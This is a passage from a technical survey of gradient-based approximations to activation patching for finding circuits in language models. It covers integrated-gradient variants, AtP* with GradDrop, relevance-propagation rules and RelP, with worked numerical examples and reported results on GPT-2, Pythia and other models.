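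EAP-IG with two steps did worse than this average, even though it also uses two gradients, probably because its formula counts from $k = 1$ to $m$ and so includes the clean prompt but never the fully corrupted one. With two steps, the points are the clean prompt and the halfway blend. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* starts from the corrupted end instead. The choice of points makes a large difference in the sigmoid example, where the true change is −0.4975.

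| Points in the average | Values of $z$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps, including the clean end | 3, 6 | −0.143 |
| Clean and corrupted ends only | 0, 6 | −0.757 |
| Five steps, including the clean end | 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8, 6 | −0.349 |
| Five steps, including the corrupted end | 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 | −0.646 |
| Five midpoints | 0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2, 5.4 | −0.498 |

Five steps overweight the flat part of the curve if they include the clean end, and the steep part if they include the corrupted end. Using the midpoints avoids both problems.

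The midpoint rule, a standard method of numerical integration, takes the gradient at fractions $(k - 0.5)/m$ of the path instead of $k/m$. For a smooth function, this makes the error shrink in proportion to $1/m^2$ instead of $1/m$, for the same number of gradient evaluations. By comparison, when the points include the clean end, doubling the number of steps in the sigmoid example from five to ten only halves the error, from 0.149 to 0.074. Midpoints make the numerical integral more accurate but don't change the path, so with enough of them the squared-activation example still gives ⅔.

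Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to make a model more or less likely to refuse a request. They could not blend embeddings, because the tokens are the same with and without steering. Instead, they increased the vector's strength from zero to its full value in ten steps and averaged the gradients. Each point on this path is the model with weaker steering, which is easier to interpret than a blend of two names.

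### Curved paths

Many of the points used by integrated gradients can still fall in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) give an example from indirect object identification in which the gradient for one edge was near zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. They regard this as a flaw, and their method bends the path to avoid such regions.

The path starts at the clean prompt. At each step, EAP-GP compares the model's output at the current point with its output on the corrupted prompt, and moves in the direction that shrinks the difference fastest. If $\gamma_j$ is the current point, $x'$ the corrupted input and $G$ the model's output, the next point is

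$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\|G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\|^2.$$

Dividing by the length of $g_j$ gives every step a length of 1, so the path keeps moving even where the gradient is small. The score is again the activation difference multiplied by the average gradient, usually over five points.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of the edges removed, the circuits from EAP-GP had a faithfulness of 80.1%, against 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for basic EAP. This was the largest reported improvement. On the greater-than task, where the model completes a range of years, the figures were much closer, at 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%. EAP-GP also recovered a published greater-than circuit better than the other two methods, but its advantage in recovering the published circuit for indirect object identification was small and appeared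 only at higher recall.

Seth and colleagues say EAP-GP needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG for the same number of steps, because each step needs an extra forward and backward pass to find the next point. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found a larger difference in their own timings. EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on indirect object identification, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG, and the ratio was almost the same on the greater-than task.

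EAP-GP finds better circuits, but this doesn't show that it estimates individual effects better. A flat stretch of the path is not an error in itself. In the sigmoid example, the midpoints at 4.2 and 5.4 contribute almost nothing, but the average is accurate because it includes them. Without them, the estimate would be −0.79, much larger in magnitude than the true effect.

EAP-GP's formula also differs from a true path integral. On a curved path, each gradient should be multiplied by the movement at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that five steps of length 1 will end at the corrupted prompt. Completeness therefore doesn't apply, even with many steps. In some of Zhang, Dong and colleagues' tests, using more than five steps made the circuits less faithful, which they attribute to unstable gradient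 directions near the corrupted prompt.

### Random perturbations

Another family of methods averages over random changes instead of following a path. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017 for image classifiers, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2).$$

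SmoothGrad was designed to remove the speckle from pictures that show which pixels matter to a classifier. In the sigmoid example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the clean activation changes the estimate only from −0.015 to −0.024. A standard deviation of 3 gives −0.155, which is enough to put the sigmoid component ahead of the linear one but is still less than a third of the true effect. Unlike integrated gradients, SmoothGrad doesn't use the corrupted value to choose where to take the gradient. Its noise spreads equally in both directions, so much of it lands further out on the flat part of the curve.

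NoiseGrad, by Bykov and colleagues, adds noise to the model's weights rather than the input, usually by multiplying each weight by a random number close to 1. It then averages the gradients over many altered models. This could move a neuron or an attention head out of a flat region, but each gradient is computed on a slightly different network from the one under study.

Both methods were developed and tested on input features, mainly pixels. Neither is among the thirteen circuit-discovery algorithms in CircuitKIT, and the studies of EAP-IG and EAP-GP don't compare against them. It is therefore an open question whether they would improve the ranking of heads, neurons or edges.

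Uniform gradient sampling, by contrast, was designed for internal edges. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) give each edge a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The edge carries its normal activation at 1, a replacement such as the corrupted activation at 0, and a blend of the two in between. They also keep a running estimate $\theta$ of the probability that the edge belongs in the circuit.

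For every prompt, it draws a new coefficient for each edge at random:

- with probability $\theta(1 - \theta)$, a blend, with $\alpha$ uniform between 0 and 1;
- with probability $\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta(1-\theta)$, the normal activation;
- otherwise, the replacement.

An edge with $\theta = 0.5$ gets a blend 25% of the time, and one with $\theta = 0.9$ gets one 9% of the time, so the method samples blends most often for the edges whose place in the circuit is least certain. It runs this partly ablated network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each blended edge's coefficient. Training then raises $\theta$ for edges that reduce the loss and lowers it for the others, with a penalty on the size of the circuit.

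The uniform blend serves the same purpose as the path in integrated gradients. If the other edges stay fixed, the average gradient over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 equals the full difference in loss between keeping the edge and replacing it. But the other edges vary from sample to sample, so the method measures the edge's effect in many partial circuits instead of in the intact model. In the model where either A or B is enough, noising A has no effect while B is present. When sampling removes B, A becomes essential, and its gradient reflects this.

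Li and Janson tested the method on two tasks in GPT-2 small, using four kinds of replacement value. At every circuit size, the circuits it found matched the full model's predictions better than those found by the other search methods, including EAP. One circuit for indirect object identification had 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC, a search that removes edges one at a time by patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Methods that optimise a mask over the network were again among the best at locating circuits, along with attribution methods.

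Uniform gradient sampling has to train its probabilities over many batches of prompts, whereas EAP-IG needs only a few passes per prompt pair. Unlike an EAP-IG score, the probability $\theta$ that uniform gradient sampling learns for an edge depends on the size penalty and on which other edges remain. A high value therefore means that the edge is useful in a small circuit, but it doesn't measure how much patching that edge alone would change the model's output.

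## Dropping layers from the backward pass and recomputing attention

Averaging the gradient over several points treats every component the same way, whatever made its clean gradient misleading. Kramár and colleagues instead designed separate fixes for saturation and cancellation, the two causes of false negatives they had identified, and added both to attribution patching to create AtP\*. To handle saturation in queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there to the output. To handle cancellation, where a component's effects along different routes nearly cancel, they repeat the backward pass, leaving out a different layer each time.

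### Recomputing the attention weights

A query or key affects the output only through its head's attention weights. Ordinary attribution patching approximates the whole route from the query to the output score with a straight line. This includes the softmax, which is almost flat when one weight is close to 1. The repair calculates the change in the attention weights exactly, then multiplies it by the gradient of the output score with respect to those weights. For a query $q$ whose head puts weight $w_k$ on position $k$, the estimate is

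$$\hat{I}_{\text{fix}}(q) = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{patched}} - w_k^{\text{clean}}\right)\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

The patched weights come from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. Doing this for every query takes about as much compute as the attention calculation in a normal forward pass.

Suppose a head attends to two positions with raw scores of 6 and 0, so the weights are 0.9975 and 0.0025. The output score rises by 2 for each unit of weight on the first position and falls by 1 for each unit on the second. The corrupted query gives both positions a raw score of 0, so both weights become 0.5. Recomputing attention gives an estimate of $2 \times (-0.4975) + (-1) \times 0.4975 = -1.49$, which is the exact effect if the rest of the network is linear. The ordinary gradient gives −0.044, about 3% of that.

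The same problem affects positions that receive very little attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the raw score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 6 for a weight of 0.0025. The clean gradient therefore misses the effect of a patch that makes the head attend to a position it had ignored, but recomputing the attention weights captures that effect.

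Values and neurons don't need this correction. A head's output is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed. Kramár and colleagues measure each neuron after its activation function, which makes the rest of the path to the output more linear.

The repair corrects only the softmax directly after the query or key. If a component in an early layer changes the query of a later head, attribution patching still uses the slope of that head's softmax. Recomputing the attention weights for one query or key at a time also doesn't correct for the redundancy that Edin and colleagues describe, in which other positions with similar information take over.

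### A faster calculation for keys

Keys take more work, because every query at the same or a later position can attend to a given key. For each of the $T$ keys, the direct method recomputes up to $T$ weights for each of up to $T$ queries, so the work grows as $T^3$.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that the softmax becomes a sigmoid when only one key changes. If patching the key at position $t$ changes its raw score for a query by $\Delta s_t$, the new weight on that position is

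$$w_t' = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{w_t}{1 - w_t} + \Delta s_t\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid. All the other weights then shrink or grow by a common factor, so the method never has to compute them one by one. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the output score with respect to the weight on position $k$, this query adds

$$\frac{w_t' - w_t}{1 - w_t}\left(g_t - \sum_k w_k g_k\right)$$

to the estimate for the key. The sum over $k$ is the same for every key, so the method calculates it once per query. The key's full estimate adds up these terms over all the queries that can attend to it.

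In the two-position example, $w_t$ falls from 0.9975 to 0.5 and the formula again gives −1.49. On a 1,024-token prompt, the shortcut cuts the work roughly a thousandfold. The query and key repairs together take less compute than two forward passes, because a full forward pass also runs the MLPs.

### Effects that cancel

A component's output reaches the final logits directly along the residual stream. It also affects them indirectly, because later layers read it and change their own outputs in response. The direct and indirect effects often have opposite signs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

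*The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured this compensation by removing attention layers from a 32-layer model. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the last layers' effects were almost entirely direct. The compensation closely matched the size of the lost direct effect only in the middle layers, so cancellation is probably most common there.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components already oppose the earlier component in the intact model. On their account, removing the earlier component removes this opposition rather than switching on a response to damage. To test this, they gradually changed the signal in one or two important neurons in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, 52 by opposing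 it and 16 by reinforcing it. This ratio may not be typical, because they had chosen units whose outputs relate to truth or falsity.

The responses were close to linear over the natural range of activations. A straight line fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted those at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. But a small error can still matter when two large effects nearly cancel.

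Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its true total effect is 1. The gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9. The estimated total is then 0.1, a tenth of the true effect, and the component ranks below others that matter much less.

### GradDrop

GradDrop, Kramár and colleagues' fix for cancellation, runs the backward pass once for each layer, setting the gradient at that layer's output to zero. No gradient passes back through that layer, but the residual stream still carries gradient around it to earlier components. Each result is therefore the true derivative of a network in which that layer's output is held at its clean value.

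Let $\hat{I}_{-\ell}(n)$ be the attribution patching estimate for component $n$ with layer $\ell$ dropped. In a model with $L$ layers, the GradDrop score is

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{L}{L-1}\cdot\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_{-\ell}(n)\right| = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_{-\ell}(n)\right|.$$

When GradDrop drops the component's own layer, the component has no route to the output, so its estimate is zero. The direct effect therefore appears in only $L-1$ of the $L$ estimates, and the factor $L/(L-1)$ makes up for the missing one.

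In the 12-layer example, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer.

| Layer dropped | Estimate for each layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that carries the indirect effect | 10 | 10 |
| The component's own layer | 0 | 0 |
| The other ten layers | 0.1 | 1 |

The estimates add up to 11, and dividing by $L - 1 = 11$ gives 1.0, which matches the true effect only by coincidence. In a 24-layer model, the same component would score $(10 + 22 \times 0.1)/23 = 0.53$. If the gradient had instead underestimated the indirect effect by 10%, the ordinary estimate would be 1.9 and GradDrop would give 2.6, which is further from the true effect. The useful result is the tenfold rise from 0.1 to 1.0, which moves the component far enough up the list for someone to test it.

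Because GradDrop averages absolute values, it doesn't show whether a component raises or lowers the output score. It also no longer estimates exactly the same quantity as activation patching. If the direct and indirect effects were +10 and −10, patching the component would change nothing, but GradDrop would still give it a score of 0.91. Kramár and colleagues see some benefit in this, because activation patching gives little weight to components whose effects the rest of the network compensates for.

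GradDrop's backward passes all share one forward pass. Reusing intermediate results reduces their total compute to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ full backward passes, or 6.5 in a 12-layer model. GradDrop also combines easily with the attention repair, because the changes in the attention weights are the same whichever layer is dropped, and only the gradients with respect to those weights need recomputing.

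### Three requirements for GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for GradDrop and argued for each. In their arguments, they divided the gradient into routes, each defined by the set of later layers it passes through. Dropping a layer removes every route that passes through it.

GradDrop should not make estimates much smaller, because this would create new false negatives. The argument that it doesn't assumes that most layers have little to do with any given component's effect. Dropping an irrelevant layer leaves the estimate unchanged, so if only $K$ later layers matter, the GradDrop score is at least $(L-K-1)/(L-1)$ times the ordinary estimate. With 12 layers, of which three matter, that is 73%. For a component in the first layer whose effect depends on all the later ones, the bound is zero, so it does not rule out a false negative.

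GradDrop should not usually make estimates much larger, which matters because false positives use up the testing budget. A large increase requires strong routes with opposing effects. In the same 12-layer case, GradDrop could triple an estimate only if the absolute effects of all the routes added up to more than eight times that estimate. Kramár and colleagues consider this unlikely in general, but this is an assumption about trained networks.

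GradDrop should make attribution estimates much larger when cancellation has hidden an effect. This depends on the gradient estimating the direct effect well, and on the indirect effect shrinking when GradDrop drops the layers that carry it. If each indirect route passes through only one later layer, the changes from dropping each layer must add up to at least the size of the indirect effect.

The third argument can fail when two layers back each other up. Suppose layers 8 and 9 can each produce the full indirect effect of −9.9, but layer 9 does so only when layer 8 doesn't. Dropping either layer leaves the other to produce the effect, so the estimate stays at 0.1 either way, and the GradDrop score is also 0.1. Kramár and colleagues call such a failure possible but intuitively unlikely. They rely on their experiments, in which GradDrop reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

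They also checked whether cancellation had caused the false negatives that GradDrop corrected. For three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates improved greatly, they divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. This ratio is 10 in the worked example. Two neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, well above the median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, but two indirect routes may have cancelled each other, which GradDrop can also reveal.

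### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested both repairs on four Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored attention components (the query, key, value and output of each head at each position) separately from neurons. They measured each model's output by the negative log probability of the correct next token.

The main measure, the cost of verified recall, is the total number of forward passes needed to rank the components and confirm the top $K$ by patching. Suppose the five most important components are in positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 of a method's list. Confirming four of them takes 5 tests, but confirming all five takes 40, plus the passes needed to produce the list. A perfect list would need only 5 tests, so the one false negative, at position 40, accounts for nearly all the extra passes.

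Ordinary attribution patching beat all the methods that didn't use gradients, including patching components in random order, patching random subsets, and patching large blocks before searching within the most important ones. AtP\* did better still. When Kramár and colleagues required finding only 90% of the top components instead of all of them, they found that the false negatives remaining under AtP\* were a small minority.

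The two repairs helped with different components. On a prompt pair about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. It doesn't help with neurons, where GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives. But GradDrop has to run all its backward passes before any component can be tested. On a summary measure that gives similar weight to short and long lists, these initial passes made AtP\* look worse than the attention repair alone.

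The methods were only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text. This is tentative evidence that attribution patching doesn't depend on a carefully matched prompt pair.

Kramár and colleagues also averaged over two larger sets of prompts, with 120 pairs for indirect object identification and 100 for choosing between "a" and "an". Recomputing attention still helped, but GradDrop helped less. Opposing effects cancel only when they are nearly equal in size, and a different prompt can change that. Because the average uses absolute values, a component with estimates of 0.1, −1.2 and 0.8 on three pairs still gets an average of 0.7, so the near-zero estimate on the first pair no longer causes it to be missed. GradDrop would also have added many backward passes for every pair.

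The recurring errors that Zhang and colleagues found don't disappear this way. A head that always attends strongly to the same kind of token will be saturated on every prompt, which may be why recomputing attention remained useful.

The experiments tested only how well each method ranks components. Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimates were to the true effect sizes, or the number of false positives, because they expected researchers to test the top components by patching. They also didn't check whether the methods found the same components as earlier manual circuit studies.

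Zhang and Wang later criticised AtP\* for correcting only local curvature, when most of the error comes from further downstream in the network. This criticism partly applies to the attention repair, which still uses a linear estimate after the softmax, but not to GradDrop, which changes how the gradient passes through whole layers. Their evidence came from the activation functions of neurons, which AtP\* doesn't try to correct, and they left AtP\* out of their main comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. The limit they identified is real, but they didn't measure how much it matters in practice.

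### Which version to use

Kramár and colleagues recommend a different version for each of three situations:

- AtP\* for a single prompt pair;
- attribution patching with recomputed attention, but without GradDrop, for attention components over many prompt pairs;
- ordinary attribution patching for neurons over many prompt pairs.

Kramár and colleagues are less confident about using gradients for whole layers, where a patch makes a larger and less linear change. There are also far fewer layers than neurons, so researchers can often patch each layer directly. A version of the gradient method that holds normalisation constant might help with these larger patches, but they analysed it only in a simplified model and did not include it in AtP\*.

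For scoring edges, they would leave out GradDrop, because two opposing routes from a component usually begin with different edges, which already receive separate scores, and because the extra backward passes would make the part of the calculation that takes the most compute several times slower. They would keep the attention repair and add a similar one for MLPs, which estimates the change in a neuron's input and then applies the activation function exactly. They calculated how much compute these edge methods need but didn't test their accuracy.

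No version of AtP\* is guaranteed to find every important component, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical check on the untested components. They patch random subsets of components many times and compare the average effect of the subsets that include a given component with the average effect of those that don't. From these differences, they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%, on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. The check assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, so strong interactions could make the limit unreliable.

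### Pathway gradients

Before GradDrop, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) had restricted gradients to part of an image classifier in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. They scored each neuron on a single image by multiplying its activation by its gradient, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and used the gradient of the smaller network to find the important pixels. In ResNet-50, they deleted about 70% of the neurons, a level chosen to change the output by 15% on average. The same procedure can also score activations inside the network.

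Deleting neurons changes the inputs to later ones, so neurons that were inactive on the original image can become active. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) shows how large this effect can be, using a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. The algorithm was designed to preserve the network's output, but about 69% of the top 10% of neurons it selected had originally been inactive.

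Their alternative, the pathway gradient, selects the neurons that contribute most to the output, holds all the others at their original values, and passes the gradient back only through the selected ones. Because it deletes nothing, the activations and the output stay the same on the original image.

The classifiers used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Khakzar and colleagues proved that the restricted version of such a network is exactly linear within some distance of the input if all the selected neurons are active, so small enough changes to the image don't change its gradient. The proof doesn't extend to transformers with a softmax and smooth activation functions, and it doesn't guarantee that the linear region is large enough to include a corrupted input.

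They tested the pixel scores in two main ways. Replacing the network's weights with random ones changed the scores, as it should if the scores depend on what the network has learned. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the classifier. Pathway gradients were much better than ordinary gradients at identifying pixels that mattered for the retrained model, and about as good as Grad-CAM, an established method that produces coarser maps.

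These tests concern pixels, so they don't show whether pathway gradients would rank internal components well. Pathway gradients might rank them poorly because the method uses gradients to choose the pathway, and may therefore exclude a saturated neuron with a near-zero score. Earlier components that act through that neuron would then lose part of their scores. Integrated gradients, which Khakzar and colleagues also used to select neurons, would reduce this risk. GradDrop makes no permanent selection, because it omits each layer from only one of its backward passes.

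## Holding parts of the network constant in the backward pass

GradDrop holds one whole layer at its clean value in each backward pass. Other methods hold smaller parts of the network constant, such as the denominator of every normalisation step, and need only one backward pass. Most of their rules for what to hold constant come from research on input attribution, which scores how much each pixel or word contributes to a prediction. Researchers later applied the same rules to attention heads, neurons and features.

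### The stop-gradient

A stop-gradient leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but gives it a derivative of zero in the backward pass:

$$\operatorname{sg}(y) = y, \qquad \frac{\partial \operatorname{sg}(y)}{\partial y} = 0.$$

Suppose the score is $M = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the score is 9 and its derivative is 6. Rewriting the score as $x \cdot \operatorname{sg}(x)$ still gives 9, but backpropagation treats the second factor as the constant 3, so the derivative becomes 3.

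The new derivative is the slope of a different function, the straight line $3x$, which meets the curve $x^2$ at 3 and at 0. It therefore correctly predicts that setting $x$ to zero lowers the score by 9, whereas the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 18. It is less accurate for small changes. Moving $x$ from 3 to 2 lowers the score by 5, and the ordinary gradient predicts 6 while the stop-gradient version predicts 3. Several of the rules for transformers also give up accuracy on small changes to better predict the effect of setting a value to zero.

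### Relevance conservation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score and divides it among the activations of the last layer. It then divides each activation's share, called its relevance, among the activations that feed into it, and continues back to the input. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the relevance of activation $a_i$ as

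$$R_i = a_i \rho_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is a propagation coefficient that takes the place of the gradient. Relevance conservation means that the shares in every layer add up to the same total, the output score.

For a linear score such as $M = 2a + 5b$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the shares are 6 and 5, which add up to 11. The coefficients are the ordinary gradients. LRP has other rules for linear layers, which reduce noise or favour positive contributions, but Jafari and colleagues used the plain rule.

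Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved that ordinary gradients already conserve the total in networks made of linear layers and piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, provided the bias terms also receive shares. Transformers break conservation because the shares add up to twice the product when two multiplied quantities both depend on the input, and to almost zero at a normalisation step.

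LRP-style methods repair this by changing the backward pass at four kinds of operation.

| Operation | Form used in the backward pass | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $(x - \mu)\,/\,\operatorname{sg}(\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon})$ | The denominator |
| Activation function $g$ | $x \cdot \operatorname{sg}(g(x)/x)$ | The ratio of output to input |
| Attention | $\sum_k \operatorname{sg}(w_k)\,v_k$ | The attention weights |
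| Product of $u$ and $v$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}uv + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{sg}(uv)$ | Half of the product |

Conserving the total doesn't guarantee that each component gets the right share. The total is also measured relative to zero, whereas activation patching compares the clean activation with a corrupted one.

### Normalisation, activation functions and attention

A normalisation step divides a vector by a measure of its size, so doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. This is why the shares from the ordinary gradient add up to zero. Suppose the step divides the vector $(3, 4)$ by its length, 5, and the score is the first entry of the result, $3/5 = 0.6$. The ordinary gradient is 0.128 for the first entry and −0.096 for the second, and multiplying by the activations gives shares of 0.384 and −0.384. If the denominator is held constant at 5, the shares are 0.6 and 0.

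Each version predicts the effect of removing one of the two entries well. Setting the first entry to zero lowers the score by 0.6. The frozen version predicts this exactly, while the ordinary gradient predicts a drop of only 0.384. Setting the second entry to zero raises the score by 0.4, because the vector gets shorter and the first entry makes up more of it. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.384, but the frozen version predicts no change. Freezing normalisation therefore measures a component's direct contribution and ignores how it rescales everything else.

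The identity rule for activation functions replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. Many language models use SiLU, the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid. The rule holds $\sigma(x)$ constant, so the ratio is $\sigma(x)$. SiLU has a flat point near $x = -1.28$, where the ordinary gradient is zero but the ratio is 0.22, so components that act through a neuron at that point still get a nonzero score.

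At $x = 2$, the ratio is 0.881 and the ordinary slope is 1.091. Lowering $x$ to zero reduces the output by 1.76, which the identity rule predicts exactly and the ordinary gradient overestimates at 2.18. Lowering $x$ only to 1 reduces the output by 1.03, and the ordinary gradient's estimate of 1.09 is closer than the identity rule's 0.88.

In attention, the input affects a head's output through both the values and the weights on them. Holding the weights constant turns the head into a fixed weighted sum, which is linear in the values and conserves relevance. The attribution scores then describe what information the head moves between positions, but not why it attends to those positions.

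### The half rule for products

Edin and colleagues illustrate double counting with the product of a query and a key. Suppose an input $X = 3$ determines both, with $Q = 4X = 12$ and $K = 5X = 15$. Their product is 180, and setting $X$ to zero lowers it by 180. The derivative adds one term for the effect through the query and one for the effect through the key:

$$3 \times (4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5) = 3 \times 120 = 360.$$

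For a product of two factors, the estimate is twice the true change, and halving the gradient corrects it. The error grows when one product feeds into another. For example, squaring a number three times gives $x^8$, and multiplying its derivative by $x$ gives $8x^8$, eight times the function's value. Edin and colleagues halve the gradient in three places: where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and in gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors entry by entry.

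But halving is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than the other. Suppose $Q$ and $K$ are still 12 and 15, but several components contribute to each. Removing a component that supplies a fraction $p$ of $Q$ and a fraction $q$ of $K$ lowers the product by $180(p + q - pq)$. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of $180(p + q)$, and the half rule predicts $90(p + q)$.

| Share of the query | Share of the key | True fall | Ordinary gradient | Half rule |
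|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| 100% | 0% | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| 10% | 10% | 34.2 | 36 | 18 |

The half rule gives a component that supplies only the query a score of half its true effect. Even a component that contributes equally to both factors scores about half its true effect if its contributions are small. But when ten components each supply a tenth of both factors, their halved scores add up to the correct total of 180, while their ordinary scores add up to 360. The half rule is therefore suited to dividing the joint effect of many components among them, and often gives the wrong value for the effect of removing one.

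Conservation doesn't require an equal split between the query and key routes. Mehri and colleagues proved that the total is conserved for any weights $a$ and $b$ on the two routes that satisfy $a + b = 1$. A component that feeds only the query would need all the weight on the query route, and one that feeds only the key would need it all on the key route, so no fixed split works for both. According to Edin and colleagues, Achtibat and colleagues had justified the equal split with Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added.

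The rule changes the ranking of components only when some depend more on products than others, because halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. For example, a component that acts mainly through gated MLPs will fall relative to one that writes directly to the output.

### A geometric test of frozen normalisation

Nanda proposed freezing the normalisation denominator when patching the whole residual stream. The clean and corrupted streams tend to have similar lengths but may point in very different directions, and a linear approximation to normalisation is inaccurate for such a change. Kramár and colleagues analysed this proposal in a minimal model that only divides a vector by its length.

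They set the clean vector to $(1, 0)$ and the corrupted one to $(x, y)$. The true output is then $(x, y)$ divided by its length. The ordinary gradient estimates it as $(1, y)$, and freezing the denominator gives $(x, y)$. The two estimates differ only in how they treat changes along the clean vector, which the ordinary gradient ignores and the frozen version counts in full. The distances from the true output are

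$$\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - \frac{2(x + y^2)}{\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{frozen}} = \left|\sqrt{x^2 + y^2} - 1\right|.$$

| Corrupted vector | True output | Ordinary error | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, at a right angle: (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Same direction, 10% longer: (1.1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Same length, turned by 10°: (0.985, 0.174) | (0.985, 0.174) | 0.015 | 0 |

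Freezing is exact whenever the vector's length stays the same, but the ordinary gradient is almost exact too if the vector turns only slightly. A small change in length gives the ordinary gradient a much larger advantage than a small turn gives freezing. Freezing is always more accurate when the angle between the clean and corrupted vectors is more than 60°, unless the corrupted vector extends further in the clean direction than the clean vector does. At smaller angles, freezing is often less accurate.

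Patching one head or neuron usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so Kramár and colleagues predicted that freezing would generally not help with these components. They expected that it probably would help with the residual stream itself.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) is attribution patching with the propagation coefficient in place of the gradient:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (a_n^{\text{corrupted}} - a_n^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \rho_n.$$

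This method takes the same two forward passes and one backward pass. The coefficients come from the clean run, and they conserve the total only when multiplied by the clean activations. When the formula instead uses differences between two prompts, the scores in a layer no longer have to add up to the change in the output.

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of indirect object identification prompts in eight models. Each corrupted prompt swapped the two people's roles. The researchers scored the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and measured how well the scores correlated with the effects from activation patching. The table gives the Pearson correlations to two decimal places, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

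| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
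| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP improved most on attribution patching for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Its gains for attention outputs were mostly small, between 0.005 and 0.032 in five of the models, and it did slightly worse in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching already did well on attention outputs in most models, so there was little room to improve.

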